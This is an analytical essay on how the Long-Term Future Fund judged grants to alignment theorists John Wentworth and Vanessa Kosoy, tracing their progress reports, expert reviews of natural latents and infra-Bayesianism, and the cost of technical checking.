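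Despite the missed date, Wentworth felt slightly more optimistic overall. He wrote that he had privately expected the plan to take about eight years, three for the core concepts and five for making the theory work in practice, with some overlap. His gut feeling was that the past year had matched that estimate or gone slightly better, so about seven years remained.

This is weak evidence of progress. Readers learned of the eight-year prediction and its apparent success at the same time. Wentworth was also comparing one gut feeling with another, and the one hope he had published a date for had failed. The LTFF awarded him a $180,000 grant in September 2022, after that date had passed but before he publicly reported the failure. He may well have told the fund's managers earlier, but nobody has published what they knew.

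He also changed his immediate target. In 2021 he had planned to make AI learn human values directly. At the end of 2022 that was still his main long-term goal, but he now thought researchers should first find out which possible targets an AI could represent naturally. One candidate was corrigibility, roughly a willingness to let people correct it, which he had previously doubted was coherent. A conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped persuade him that even an AI built to learn values would run into the same mathematical problems. Wentworth explained this change fully enough for a reader to disagree with any step, which is a good way to report an insight. The change did not affect his daily work, because he thought abstraction was an obstacle either way.

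### Natural latents

In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth, who was by then working with David Lorell, named natural latents as the past year's most legible progress. A latent is a variable that one infers instead of observing directly. A natural latent is a summary with two particular properties, both of which the tea can illustrate.

Assume that someone has stirred the tea well and that it contains nothing but tea. Any spoonful then has the same temperature as the rest, so one spoonful is enough to find the temperature of the whole cup. And once someone knows that temperature, examining one spoonful tells them nothing more about another. For a system with parts X₁ to Xₙ and a summary Λ, the simplest exact version of these conditions is:

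- **Redundancy.** Each part determines the summary on its own, so there is a function fᵢ with Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for every part i.
- **Mediation.** The parts are independent once the summary is known, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).

If the tea might be sweetened, its temperature alone doesn't satisfy the second condition, mediation, because someone who knows only the temperature can still learn about one spoonful by tasting another. To satisfy mediation, the summary must also include sweetness.

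These conditions matter because they limit how much different minds' concepts can differ. Suppose the system has two parts, X and Y, and Λ is a natural latent. Another mind uses its own summary, M, and we know only that X and Y are independent given M. By redundancy, Λ can be calculated from X alone or from Y alone. Given M, the results of these two calculations are independent yet always equal, which is possible only if M fixes Λ. The other mind's summary must therefore contain everything in the natural latent, though it may contain more. If M is also a natural latent, the same argument shows that Λ fixes M, so each mind can translate its concept exactly into the other's.

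Real spoonfuls differ slightly in temperature, so a theory that requires exact equality would apply to almost nothing. This was a serious weakness of Wentworth's earlier results, which often held only in the limit of infinitely large systems. In the 2023 report he listed three improvements: natural latents didn't need infinite systems, tolerated approximation, and worked with any model that assigns probabilities, whereas the earlier theory needed a particular kind of causal diagram. At the end of 2024 he wrote that natural latents had basically solved the approximation problem, which he called the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics.

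Wentworth and Lorell develop the argument about translation in their 2025 paper, *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they can observe but may explain their observations with different hidden variables. Their theorems give conditions under which one agent can be sure that its variables can be computed from the other's, and the results still hold approximately when the conditions are only approximately met.

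For a funder, this is far better evidence than the conjectured formula of 2021. The argument for the exact case takes a paragraph, and a mathematician can check the rest from the paper. But the result is weaker than the natural abstraction hypothesis. It shows that minds must share a summary if the world contains a natural latent and their own summaries satisfy mediation. Experiments are still needed to find out whether trees, people or human values have natural latents, and Wentworth had promised in April 2021 to make those experiments possible.

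In the 2023 report, he also described how he and Lorell checked their ideas. Mostly they talked through test cases, such as a solid object that one simulation represents as connected particles and another as a grid of cells that light up where the object is. A good theory should find the same object in both. When an idea survived, they spent days programming a small example, and much longer working out what to try next. For the past couple of months they had also been experimenting with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and they hoped to turn any success into a simple product so that customers would tell them whether the theory worked.

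This was a sensible answer to the worry about losing touch with reality, because a product nobody wants is hard to explain away. But Wentworth reported no results from these tests, and unlike the year before, he didn't estimate how many years were left. A reader praised the habit of publishing plans and progress every year and wished more people did it.

### The image editor

The planned product was an image editor. Existing tools could alter images by changing variables inside a generating network. Wentworth and Lorell hoped that changing natural latents instead would make the edits match human concepts better, so that a user could move one person's head without changing the rest of the image. They spent three or four months in late 2023 and early 2024 trying the quickest method at every step. They thought the project might fail but would teach them something even if it did.

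At the end of 2024 Wentworth reported that the editor hadn't worked very well. Worse, they had learned little from trying, and both now considered the project a serious mistake. They had also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid flow, hoping to eventually build a much better simulator, but had nothing notable to report. The year's other results were theoretical, and Wentworth had not yet written them all up.

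A reader asked how this failure fit with the 2022 image-network test, which had "worked quite well". Wentworth replied that the earlier test had used a small network for handwritten digits, and that the degree of success had been about the same both times. In 2022 he had been satisfied if he could move anything in the image in a natural way, but by 2024 he wanted to move a particular person's head.

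So Wentworth had described similar results as a success in one report and a failure in another. He had good reason to raise his standard, and he answered the question frankly. But someone who read only the yearly reports would have concluded that the work had gone backwards, when it had stayed about where it was. If he had published the first experiment with a description of the test, readers could have seen this.

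His view of the field changed even more. In the 2022 report he thought a shared approach was forming somewhat faster than expected, and he gave a 40% chance that most alignment researchers would be decoding the internal language of neural networks within one or two years. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope of such a shift soon. He now put the chance of a good outcome below 50%, and assumed that he and Lorell would have to do more of the work themselves.

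He also gave a new estimate, made with Lorell earlier that year, that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. He thought this was possible, because working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive, and a working cycle of experiments might do the same again. He was pleased with their progress, and wrote that their results went far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from two people.

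This estimate is hard to compare with the seven years he gave in 2022, because Wentworth didn't say which deadline he had in mind. If he meant about ten years, one of his guesses for the arrival of AGI, then the work would take thirty to forty years at their current speed. Some of the difference probably comes from his having given up on outside help, which left more of the work to the two of them. But a funder who relied on his estimates would have seen the time remaining grow several times over during the two years in which he produced his best theoretical result.

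### The missing foothold

The latest report, *The Plan* (2025), appeared on December 31, 2025. Wentworth described natural latents as a major foothold for understanding abstraction, and arguably the only rigorous one so far. He wrote that he and Lorell now had to find the next foothold and did not yet know what it would look like.

Wentworth identified specific gaps in what natural latents explain. They can help identify which variables belong in a description of a gas, but they are little help in finding the law that connects those variables. They also help determine what information one part of a system passes to another, but not how best to represent it. For example, many technical drawings, from electronic circuits to charts of which task depends on which, consist of boxes joined by lines. Wentworth suspected that the popularity of this format reflects something general about abstraction,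 but he had no proof.

He understood even less about the other half of the problem, which is how a trained network stores what it has learned about the world. He recommended an earlier essay for a rough sense of what an answer might look like, but warned that its approach probably wasn't the right one. A list of problems like this is useful to a funder because specialists can judge whether the problems are the right ones and can recognise a solution if one appears. It doesn't help much in estimating how long a solution will take.

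This time Wentworth did not estimate how much work was left. Half of the eight years he had privately allowed in 2021 had gone by, but he did not revisit that figure or the missing factor of three or four. He also did not report what had become of the other image-network project he and Lorell had been working on at the end of 2024. He may reasonably have thought estimates pointless while the next step was unknown. But outsiders could hold him to his earlier estimates more easily than to anything else in his reports, even when the estimates turned out wrong.

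In the comments, a reader quoted the 2024 remark about needing to be three to four times as productive, took it to assume about ten years until AGI, and argued that Wentworth did not seem to be making much progress relative to how close he had claimed to be. The reader also thought he was jumping from a few examples to a theory of all concepts, rather than climbing gradually from particular observations to general laws, as Francis Bacon wanted scientists to do. For example, they said the theory seemed to lump together a particular tree and the general concept "tree", which are very different things. They suspected the theory was too simple to be useful and asked for concrete evidence that it would help point AI systems at the right goals.

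The reader admitted that they hadn't followed the research in detail since the summer of 2024, so they judged its pace mainly from Wentworth's own statements, as most funders would have to. A second reader agreed with the criticism and guessed that at least 10,000 existing contributions had added as much to human understanding of concepts as natural latents had. The first reader strongly disagreed with this guess and ranked Wentworth's writing on the philosophy of alignment third among everyone they knew of, ahead of Wittgenstein's. The second reader then conceded that the number might be closer to 1,000, and placed Wentworth very likely among the ten people with the best public understanding of alignment.

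If a funder had asked these two readers for references, both might have warmly praised Wentworth's ability, even though they doubted that his main project was close to success. Nobody in the thread answered the point about pace or another reader's question about how Wentworth's expectations for AGI had changed over the year.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment theorist, listed his work and plans by thread in his review of his 2025 research. Readers can compare lists like this from two different years to see which threads continued and which stopped. Wentworth's question-and-answer format is better for explaining why he believes a problem is important, but readers have to remember earlier projects, such as the image editor, on their own. If he keeps to his usual schedule, his next report is due in December 2026.

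## What expert readers found in Wentworth's research

Anyone who read only Wentworth's updates had to take his word for what his theorems showed. In March 2023, six months after the LTFF awarded him $180,000, four people who had examined the mathematics published two reviews of his work. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023) reviewed the whole research programme in *Natural Abstractions*. Twelve days later, Nate Soares of MIRI published *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, which is shorter, more personal and harsher.

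Soares had worked on a similar idea at MIRI years earlier, without success, and hoped Wentworth could take it further. In 2022 he questioned Wentworth throughout a shared cross-country trip that airline mishaps stretched to about 36 hours, and they continued the discussion online. Soares never understood the material as fully as he wanted to, and he published the draft unfinished after it had sat for about a year.

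Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed the work for a different reason. One of them later explained that many junior researchers were excited about natural abstractions and that some were too optimistic about its progress. Jenner wrote most of the text and split the hypothesis into nine separate claims. Chan wrote out a full proof of the Telephone Theorem, and Lang did the same for the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. They checked their understanding with Wentworth in person and showed him a draft. Lang worked on the review as a participant in MATS, a programme the LTFF also funded, so the fund may have indirectly paid for part of a review of its own grantee.

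### A theorem about infinitely many windows

Soares focused on a theorem that Wentworth had offered as a way to define natural abstractions, and illustrated it with windows. Someone who forgets everything about one window can recover a lot about it, such as its likely height and tint, by looking at other windows. Wentworth's idea was roughly that the concept "window" consists of whatever people can recover this way.

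To make this precise, he started with a collection of variables X₁, X₂ and so on. Pick one at random, forget its value, and draw a new value that fits all the others. Repeat this forever. Call the information that survives F(X). Wentworth claimed that F(X) contains everything that one part of the collection can reveal about parts far away from it. In symbols, for any fact f(X) that contains a finite amount of information,

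I(f(X); Xₖ, Xₖ₊₁, … | F(X)) → 0 as k → ∞.

Here I is mutual information, or how much one thing reveals about another, in this case to someone who already knows F(X).

Soares found a counterexample in which the same variable appeared over and over. Wentworth answered that the variables had to be distinct, and confirmed that the theorem therefore needed infinitely many of them. Soares then built a case in which the infinite collection behaved differently from the limit of larger and larger finite ones. He asked how the theorem could explain anything about windows, since there are only finitely many.

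For example, suppose each window on a street has the same tint as its left-hand neighbour, except for a one-in-a-trillion chance of switching between clear and dark. On a street with a thousand windows, the first and last almost certainly match, so tint is the kind of shared property the theory should identify. On an infinite street, the tint switches so many times that the first window gives no information about windows far enough away, so F(X) leaves tint out. The theorem holds for the infinite street, but someone who applied its result to the thousand-window street would wrongly conclude that its windows share no tint.

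Soares didn't doubt the theorem, and he thought someone could probably repair it to cover finite collections. He had tried a little himself and given up. Chan and colleagues raised the same objection with a different example. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone a few feet away, but noise drowns out that information long before it reaches another galaxy. A theory of what survives at infinite distance would omit the gear's speed and most other things people have words for.

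### A summary that the theorem took for granted

When Soares asked how this would lead to a theory of everyday concepts, Wentworth pointed him to the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem from his 2021 update.

The theorem was little help to Soares because he wanted to know when and why short summaries of data exist, and the theorem assumes that one does. For example, a surveyor might measure thousands of people's heights to estimate the population's true average and spread. If heights follow the usual bell curve, the surveyor can replace all the measurements with their own average and spread without losing any information about the true values. The theorem describes what the measurements must be like if such a summary exists.

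Statisticians know of distributions with a single unknown number for which no short summary of the data keeps everything relevant, so Wentworth was wrong to think it was enough for the unknown quantities to be few. In the chat log that Soares published, Wentworth admitted that he had again failed to distinguish the unknown quantities from the summary, and agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems". In his 2021 update, he had written only that he wasn't sure how to apply the theorem. A funder could have learned from the update that something was missing, but not what it was or how much it mattered.

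Soares also described a conversation in which Wentworth seemed to change his mind. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, because a market can pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose a trader offers a deal that costs Alice $1 and gives Bob $3, and Alice refuses. The trader then offers the reverse, and Bob refuses. If they had accepted both deals, each would have gained $2. Soares objected that two capable people would see this, take both deals and settle any difference between themselves. Wentworth didn't follow the objection in the abstract, but accepted it when Soares used the example of Alice and Bob. He later confirmed that Soares's written version of the conversation did not importantly misrepresent his views.

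Soares thought it was rare for someone to change their mind so quickly. A fund manager can use that observation without understanding any of the mathematics. It is hard to get from a progress update because the researcher chooses which mistakes to discuss.

### What survived a full proof

Chan and colleagues established that the Telephone Theorem is correct, and that the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem is also correct, apart from some technical conditions they had yet to settle. Both theorems had been public for about a year and a half, and nobody else had written out complete proofs.

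Other results did less well. Wentworth told the reviewers that the first theorem in his post on redundant information had an incorrect proof sketch and might be false. By March he had also withdrawn the proof about the mathematical form of abstractions that he had reported in December 2022, and he thought there was an 80% chance that the statement itself was wrong. A funder who relied on the December report would have credited him with a result he no longer claimed.

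The reviewers also found that Wentworth had claimed too much for the Telephone Theorem. He had cited it as showing that distant parts of a system interact only through a fairly short summary, and had called this part of his hypothesis basically proven. But the theorem doesn't limit the summary's length. It holds even if every layer passes on everything it receives, which would make the summary as long as the original.

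A subtler problem was that Wentworth's 2021 update described exact equality between layers, when the quantities only have to get closer and closer. The chance of some original event, as calculated from successive layers, might be 70.1%, 70.01% and 70.001%, and never become exactly equal. Wentworth knew this and had devoted a section of his original post on the theorem to it, but he left it out of the update. The reviewers suspected that many people who had read only a summary would miss it.

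The expert readers also identified two gaps that proving the existing theorems would not fill. One is that measuring information ignores how a mind stores it. An encrypted letter contains all the information in the original, but is useless to someone without the key. Similarly, two minds could hold the same information about trees in forms that neither could translate, and finding human concepts inside an AI system depends on translation being practical.

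The other gap is that the results depend on how one describes the system. In the reviewers' example, two particles are always on the same side of a line, so each particle's position reveals something about the other's. A physicist could equally well record the midpoint between the particles and the distance between them, which in this case reveal nothing about each other. The second description contains no shared information, even though the particles are the same.

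### Wentworth's replies

Wentworth accepted most of this. He replied to Chan and colleagues that he had been "a bit overexcited" about the short summaries, and that finite systems and the storage of concepts were already his main concerns. He disagreed about the choice of description, arguing that physical influences are local, so there is a strongly preferred way to divide the world into parts. A physicist who works on a related problem in quantum mechanics commented that several researchers in that field also rely on locality. One reviewer was still doubtful, because the midpoint of a group of particles seemed perfectly reasonable to describe.

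Wentworth also defended his informal style. He thought adding rigour before finding the right definitions wasted effort, and that academics do it mainly to make their work harder to attack. The reviewer sympathised, but pointed out that Wentworth's posts gave the impression that most of the theory was finished. Wentworth conceded that the reviewer's instincts might be better than his own, since the finite case had turned out harder than he expected.

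He made the same concession to Soares, adding that they had talked when he was most confident in the mathematics. He doubted that this fully explained their disagreement.

| Criticism | Kind | Wentworth's response | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument about markets fails | Correctness | Changed his mind | None needed |
| The proof announced in December 2022 is wrong | Correctness | Reported the error himself | No repair known |
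| The main theorem needs infinitely many variables | Relevance | Agreed | Natural latents largely answer it |
| The existence of short summaries is assumed | Relevance | Agreed | Open |
| The theory ignores how minds store concepts | Relevance | Agreed | Open at the end of 2025 |
| The results depend on how one describes the system | Relevance | Disagreed | Also applies to natural latents |
| The Telephone Theorem doesn't show that summaries are short | Exposition | Admitted claiming too much | None needed |
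| Too few formal proofs | Method | Defended his choice | The 2025 paper contains proofs |
| Too few experiments | Method | Ran them for his own learning | Several attempts, few published results |

A funder should probably worry least about the two errors, because Wentworth admitted both and neither result was essential to the programme. The criticisms of method are partly a matter of taste, and a fund that pays for speculative theory has already accepted that formal proofs may come late. The reviewers' strongest criticism of his method was that there had been no major test of the hypothesis almost two years after he announced the project.

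The most serious criticisms concern relevance. A theorem can pass every check and still give no reason to expect the result the funder hoped to pay for. Natural latents removed the worst of these problems within the year, though they tolerate only limited approximation. The *Natural Abstraction* index on the discussion site LessWrong lists a June 2024 post titled *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. Natural latents also don't answer Soares's other question, about when short summaries exist.

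Exposition matters more to a funder than to a specialist, because a fund manager mostly sees the prose, whereas Soares could look past it to Wentworth's theorem. Soares traced Wentworth's claims back to the mathematics and complained that it didn't support them. He considered the charitable reading that Wentworth had meant his results only as suggestive, but Wentworth, commenting on a draft, rejected that reading and supplied a quotation as evidence.

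A reader who asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two had a different impression. Wentworth had always told this reader that he had nothing robust in the mathematics yet and nothing that would definitely convince an outsider. Soares replied that he had heard similar caveats and still thought Wentworth oversold his results. If both were right, a manager who talked to Wentworth would have formed a more modest view of his progress than one who relied on his posts.

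### What the fund could have known

Soares found these problems around spring 2022, before the $180,000 grant, but published them only after it. The LTFF could have asked him for a reference that summer, but nobody has said publicly whether it did.

The reviewer ended by saying that he was, on net, enthusiastic about Wentworth's research directions, because good intuitions are harder to acquire than caution about one's own theorems. He might well have said yes if asked whether Wentworth deserved more money. But if asked what the theorems proved, he would have said that the main one didn't apply to a world with finitely many windows. He could therefore have given both a warm reference and a damaging technical review without contradicting himself. The short opinions that Hubinger collected from MIRI researchers in 2021 addressed only the first kind of question, at least in the form he published.

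The LTFF's next grant to Wentworth, for $200,000, is dated July 2023, four months after the reviews. No published source shows that either review influenced that grant or any other. The managers may have read the reviews and still thought the work worth funding, or they may not have considered them.

There is better evidence of how one manager questioned him. *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* (Wentworth, Habryka and Lorell, 2023), published on 20 October 2023, is a conversation that Habryka suggested while evaluating an LTFF application from Wentworth. This may have been the application for the $200,000, if the listed date isn't the date of the final decision, or a later one. Neither review comes up in the conversation.

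Habryka said he had liked much of Wentworth's past work but needed to understand the current direction, at least in broad terms, before he finished his evaluation. Wentworth stated his new result about natural latents, and Habryka asked what the terms and symbols meant. Habryka then proposed a counterexample in which someone carves the same social security number into two oak trees. Anyone who examines all the oaks but one can still read the number, so it seems to meet the condition for being part of the concept "oak". Wentworth called this a great example and explained that the condition should allow for leaving out more than one tree.

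This was a small but real piece of technical review, and Habryka found a loophole in a definition he had only just heard. But when Lorell said that the results also held approximately, with well-defined error bounds, Habryka replied that he was confused about how that could be true and would "take it as given for now". Later he said he would like to see a rough proof, then moved on to broader questions. Both reviews had criticized the earlier theory's handling of approximation. Habryka, an intelligent evaluator who had followed Wentworth's work for years, accepted the claimed repair on trust, at least during that conversation.

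In the comments, Mowshowitz objected that the evaluator seemed to want explanations of incremental progress in return for continued funding, when researchers need room for deep, private work. Wentworth answered that they had been discussing how he could check his own ideas, not the conditions of a grant. Mowshowitz then took a few seconds to write "fund this John Wentworth character?", which amounts to a public reference but contains no information about the theorems.

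### The price of checking

The LTFF had about twelve hours for each grant. Soares's journey with Wentworth lasted three times as long, though they can't have spent all of it on mathematics, and Soares still did not fully understand the research afterwards. Chan and colleagues did not publish how many hours they spent. If each of the three worked for only two forty-hour weeks, they spent 240 hours in total, about as much as the fund spent on twenty grants.

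At $90 an hour, roughly the rate Wentworth received under his 2022 grant, such a review would cost $21,600. That is 58% of the LTFF's average grant, so buying one for every theorist would not have been sensible. But it is 12% of the $180,000 Wentworth received that year, and about 3% of everything funders awarded or recommended for his work between 2019 and 2025. Reviewing the few theorists who repeatedly seek large sums seems affordable, even if each review took twice as many hours.

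Finding an expert reviewer may be harder than paying for one. The *Natural abstractions* entry in an online survey of AI safety research estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on the subject, and Wentworth is one of them. He said in the conversation with Habryka that fewer than half a dozen people had ever usefully identified technical problems in his work. In his post on redundant information, he skipped over some mathematical subtleties in the hope that a mathematician would clean them up, but according to Chan and colleagues, none had. Both reviews also took Wentworth's time, since they depended on his willingness to answer questions at length.

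Once a review is public, other people can use it with little effort. LessWrong estimates the reading time at 45 minutes for the longer review and 18 for the shorter, so a manager could read both in about an hour, but might still miss the verdict. One co-author of the longer review later stood by its criticisms but regretted that it hadn't conveyed an overall judgement. He found Wentworth's writing "wildly more optimistic" than his own view and didn't think the review had made that clear enough.

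## Vanessa Kosoy: renewing work the evaluator could not follow

When Habryka questioned Wentworth in 2023, he understood enough to find a loophole in a definition. But when he wrote up the LTFF's two grants to the theorist Vanessa Kosoy, each for about $100,000, he admitted both times that he didn't really understand her main research.

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims at a general mathematical theory of agents, systems that model the world and use the model to pursue goals. With such a theory, researchers could prove that a particular AI design is safe under stated assumptions, much as cryptographers do for protocols. The best-known part is infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel. It addresses the problem that the real world may not match any hypothesis the agent can consider, which was introduced in plain terms on AXRP (2021), Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk research.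 An ordinary Bayesian agent spreads its belief over complete descriptions of the world, and the usual guarantees can fail if all of them are wrong. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave parts of the description open. In the simplest version, which Kosoy explained in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), it considers a set of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst-case expected value. Suppose a farmer knows only that the chance of rain is between 30% and 70%. Wheat earns 10 if it rains and nothing otherwise, while barley always earns 4. Wheat's expected earnings could be as low as 3, so the farmer plants barley.

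The farmer makes one decision, but Kosoy wants guarantees for agents that learn over a long time with limited computing power. To follow the proofs, a reader needs learning theory, complexity theory, convex analysis and, in places, category theory. Kosoy and Appel posted fourteen instalments of the theory and its proofs between August 2020 and November 2021. The reading times listed in LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* index add up to eight hours, about two thirds of the staff time the LTFF had for a whole grant, and proofs take much longer to read than their length suggests. Kosoy and Appel later added a note to the opening post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, saying they no longer recommend the series to newcomers, partly because the notation is obsolete.

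### Habryka's reasons, twice

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020), Habryka explained the first grant to Kosoy. He hadn't had the chance to understand Kosoy's agenda fully, so he relied mainly on references. Researchers at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, along with a few independent researchers, were strongly positive. Not all of them considered the agenda the most promising in the field, but almost all thought it was worth pursuing and that Kosoy should get the money.

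He also had some evidence of his own, having benefited from her research on two neighbouring subjects. One was quantilization, in which an AI picks at random from the better options instead of taking the very best. The other was inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. He praised her critiques of other researchers' work as well. He was more excited about this grant than any other in that round.

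The second grant covered half of Kosoy's stipend for two years, and MIRI paid the other half. In an explanation published by Bergal and colleagues, Habryka wrote that he had engaged relatively little with the central agenda and had found nobody else who could explain it to him fairly simply. He again cited positive references, as well as comments in other online discussions that suggested a deep understanding of alignment. He guessed that the research would expose confusions and mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence will work, but he was deferring to others so heavily that he did "not particularly trust" his specific predictions.

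This is unusually candid for a public explanation of a grant. The case for the grant was also nearly the same as in 2020, although Kosoy had since had a year or more to use the first $100,000. Habryka linked to various blog posts that had come out of her research, but he didn't name a result or say whether anyone had checked one. A new applicant with the same references and comments would have had almost as strong a case. Kosoy may have sent the fund a detailed private update, but the published reasons don't depend on one.

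Habryka had heard that Filan's podcast episode with Kosoy was a better introduction than earlier material, but it hadn't come out when he evaluated the grant. The podcast, AXRP, released episodes with Kosoy in March 2021 and April 2022. Habryka probably meant the second, since the payout report covers grants from January 2022 onwards. If so, he evaluated the renewal in late 2021 or early 2022, around the time Kosoy published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a large extension of the theory that no longer gives the agent a privileged place in its own picture of the universe. The index lists a reading time of about an hour and a half for that post and its proofs.

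### Kosoy's accounts of her progress

Kosoy published her fullest progress update, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, in April 2023, so it probably came too late for the renewal. Unlike Wentworth's yearly reports, it is organised by problem. She starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable description of its surroundings, and lists five main problems with it as a model of intelligence. For example, AIXI needs unlimited computing power, and its goals can concern only what it observes directly. She then sets out eighteen numbered research directions, most with some known results and possible next steps. She wanted to recruit people, and argued that many of the problems were ready for researchers to work on in parallel.

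Overall, she thought progress had been pretty good for the hours worked and that no obstacle had cast doubt on the whole project. Most of the work was still ahead, and she found it much harder to say whether a solution would arrive in time. These are her own judgments. She didn't say how many hours the work had taken, and only a specialist could tell whether an obstacle was serious.

One serious obstacle was the monotonicity principle, which Kosoy called a "bizarre constraint on values" in infra-Bayesian physicalism. Under it, the theory can't represent someone who thinks it is bad for certain computations to run, such as a detailed simulation of a person in pain. In 2023 she had only "wildly speculative explanations" for this. Around the end of 2024, in a review of her own report, she called it by far the biggest issue with the framework and announced a proposed solution. To her credit,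 she had disclosed the problem from the start, but a manager who couldn't follow the mathematics would have learned how much it mattered only once she thought she could fix it.

She also added corrections to the report. One conjecture, roughly that two substantially different sets of goals can't produce the same ideal behaviour, is false as she had stated it. A type of model she proposed as a first step already existed under another name, and she hadn't known that other researchers had made significant progress on one of her open directions. She had warned that the section containing the model and the open direction might overlook known results.

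A manager can use this information, and check whether promised papers appear, without understanding any of the theorems. The 2023 report mentions an upcoming paper on a simple kind of repeated choice under uncertainty, which Kosoy released in May 2024 as her master's thesis, *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*. In her review around the end of 2024, she promised two more. One, with Appel as first author, came out in April 2025. It extends the most general known theory of regret bounds, which limit how much worse an agent does than one that knew the truth from the start. Kosoy notes in her announcement, *New Paper*, that the new bounds are not quite as tight as the originals. The other paper is on the 2026 programme of the Conference on Learning Theory. A researcher who repeatedly finishes the papers she announces is probably reliable, though the papers could still be unimportant.

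Her priorities changed too. By the end of 2024, the approach to groups of agents that she considered most promising hadn't existed when she wrote the report. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated request on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher for CORAL, her group with Appel. She named three areas of focus: how learners exploit structure in the world, agents that reason about their own computations, and interactions between agents. Physicalism was not among them, although she still listed the alignment proposal based on it as one candidate.

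Kosoy answered the Manifund form's question about the team's track record by saying that she and Appel had produced much relevant research over the years, alone and with others, but she named none of it. The request raised no money and drew no comments. Donors may have had many reasons not to fund it, but her answer gave anyone who didn't already know her work little to judge it by.

### People who could have read it

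It is a little surprising that Habryka struggled to find someone to explain the agenda, because at least two people outside the project had tried in public by the end of 2021. Adam Shimi, another LTFF grantee, posted a long explanation of infra-Bayesianism that January, and Steven Byrnes published his take on Kosoy's views in September. Habryka may not have known of these posts, or may not have found them simple enough. Thomas Larsen, who later became a guest manager at the fund, wrote another explanation in May 2022. The LTFF was also helping to pay for explanations of research that its managers couldn't follow. In the same payout report as Kosoy's renewal, Bergal recommended more money for Filan's podcast, partly because she had found talks easier to understand than papers.

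An explanation can be useful, however, without being good enough for checking the work. In March 2023 Wentworth offered $500 to anyone who could explain infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory, and others added $980. No entry did exactly what he had asked. As he reported in *Result of the bounty contest to explain infra-Bayes*, he paid three quarters of the money to David Matolcsi, whose explanation contained no mathematics. Wentworth said it gave him a decent intuitive idea of what the theory does and doesn't do. A fund manager could have learned the same from it, but not whether the theorems were true.

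Matolcsi had also done something closer to a technical review. During a SERI MATS scholarship, he compared the theory's guarantees with those of ordinary learning theory. He published the comparison in February 2023, probably about a year after Habryka's evaluation, as *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, alongside a post titled *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*. A funder most needs to know whether a new formalism achieves anything that the old one couldn't, and his comparison addresses that question.

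Kosoy thanked seven people for reading a draft of her 2023 report and finding errors. Four of them, Wentworth, Filan, Byrnes and Abram Demski, were well known in the field, and Demski had already given the fund an opinion on Wentworth. A manager looking for technical reviewers could have started with this list. But all seven missed the false conjecture and the overlooked results, so the manager couldn't assume that someone who had read the draft had checked it. Some of the other people who understand the theory well learned it from Kosoy, who recorded *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* while teaching her MATS scholars. Her former students can be honest critics, but they have usually invested months in the approach.

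Kosoy's work is easier than Wentworth's for outside experts to check because much of it uses the concepts of an established academic field. A learning theorist with no opinion about alignment can judge whether a bound is correct and new. The 2026 *Conference Program* lists her paper "Ambiguous Online Learning" alongside work from MIT and Tel Aviv University. The paper studies a learner that may give several answers at once and succeeds if at least one is right and none was predictably wrong. Its acceptance suggests that specialists outside the alignment community found the mathematics sound and interesting, though conference reviewers don't always check every line.

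They were not judging whether it would make AI safer, and readers who reviewed Kosoy's 2023 report disagreed about that. One thought the agenda was underrated and had recommended the report to colleagues in mathematics. Another called the agenda aesthetically nice but thought safety work based on AIXI was overrated compared with agendas that rely on automating research. Neither pointed to an error in a proof. A funder would have needed a learning theorist to assess the mathematics and someone else to assess its value for safety.

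### From good comments to good research

Habryka had no reader for Kosoy's central work, so he gave weight to Kosoy's writing on other subjects. This was reasonable, because a person who repeatedly finds the weak step in other people's arguments probably looks for weak steps in their own. Comments are also hard to prepare in advance, since someone else chooses the subject. Habryka knew those subjects well enough to tell a good comment from one that merely sounded good. Few managers would trust the unread proofs of a theorist whose public comments were consistently confused, so it would be odd to ignore comments that are consistently good.

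Criticism and research require partly different abilities, which weakens the inference. A critic responds to a finished argument and may need only an hour, while a theorist has to choose a question that will still matter years later, find definitions that lead to results, and notice when they don't. Many people who write perceptively about alignment have never produced an important theorem, and most of those who try will probably fail because the problems are very hard. Theorists whose agendas will fail therefore often write good comments too. Such comments help a funder rule out people with poor judgment, but they don't help much in choosing among the rest. A manager is also likely to find a comment perceptive when he already agrees with it.

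Kosoy's research on quantilization and inverse reinforcement learning is better evidence than her comments. It is close to her main subject (her 2023 report describes quantilization as a special case of infra-Bayesianism), and it was technical work that Habryka knew and had found useful. If he could judge it in detail, he had a sample of her research and only had to assume that the rest was of similar quality. He cited it for the first grant but not for the second, when he mentioned only her contributions to other conversations.

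How much a manager can rely on such evidence also depends on what he is deciding. It seems enough to justify a first grant to a capable person with an unusual idea. By the time of a renewal, the funder has already paid for a period of work and could ask what came of it, which more good comments on other subjects don't show.

### MIRI's half of the stipend

MIRI's contribution could have filled this gap. MIRI employed researchers with the training to read Kosoy's work, and it was spending its own money, whereas a referee who praises someone to a fund loses no money if the praise is wrong. An institution that pays half of a salary for two years also has a reason to keep following the work. If someone at MIRI had gone through the proofs before MIRI agreed to pay, the LTFF benefited from a technical review at no extra cost.

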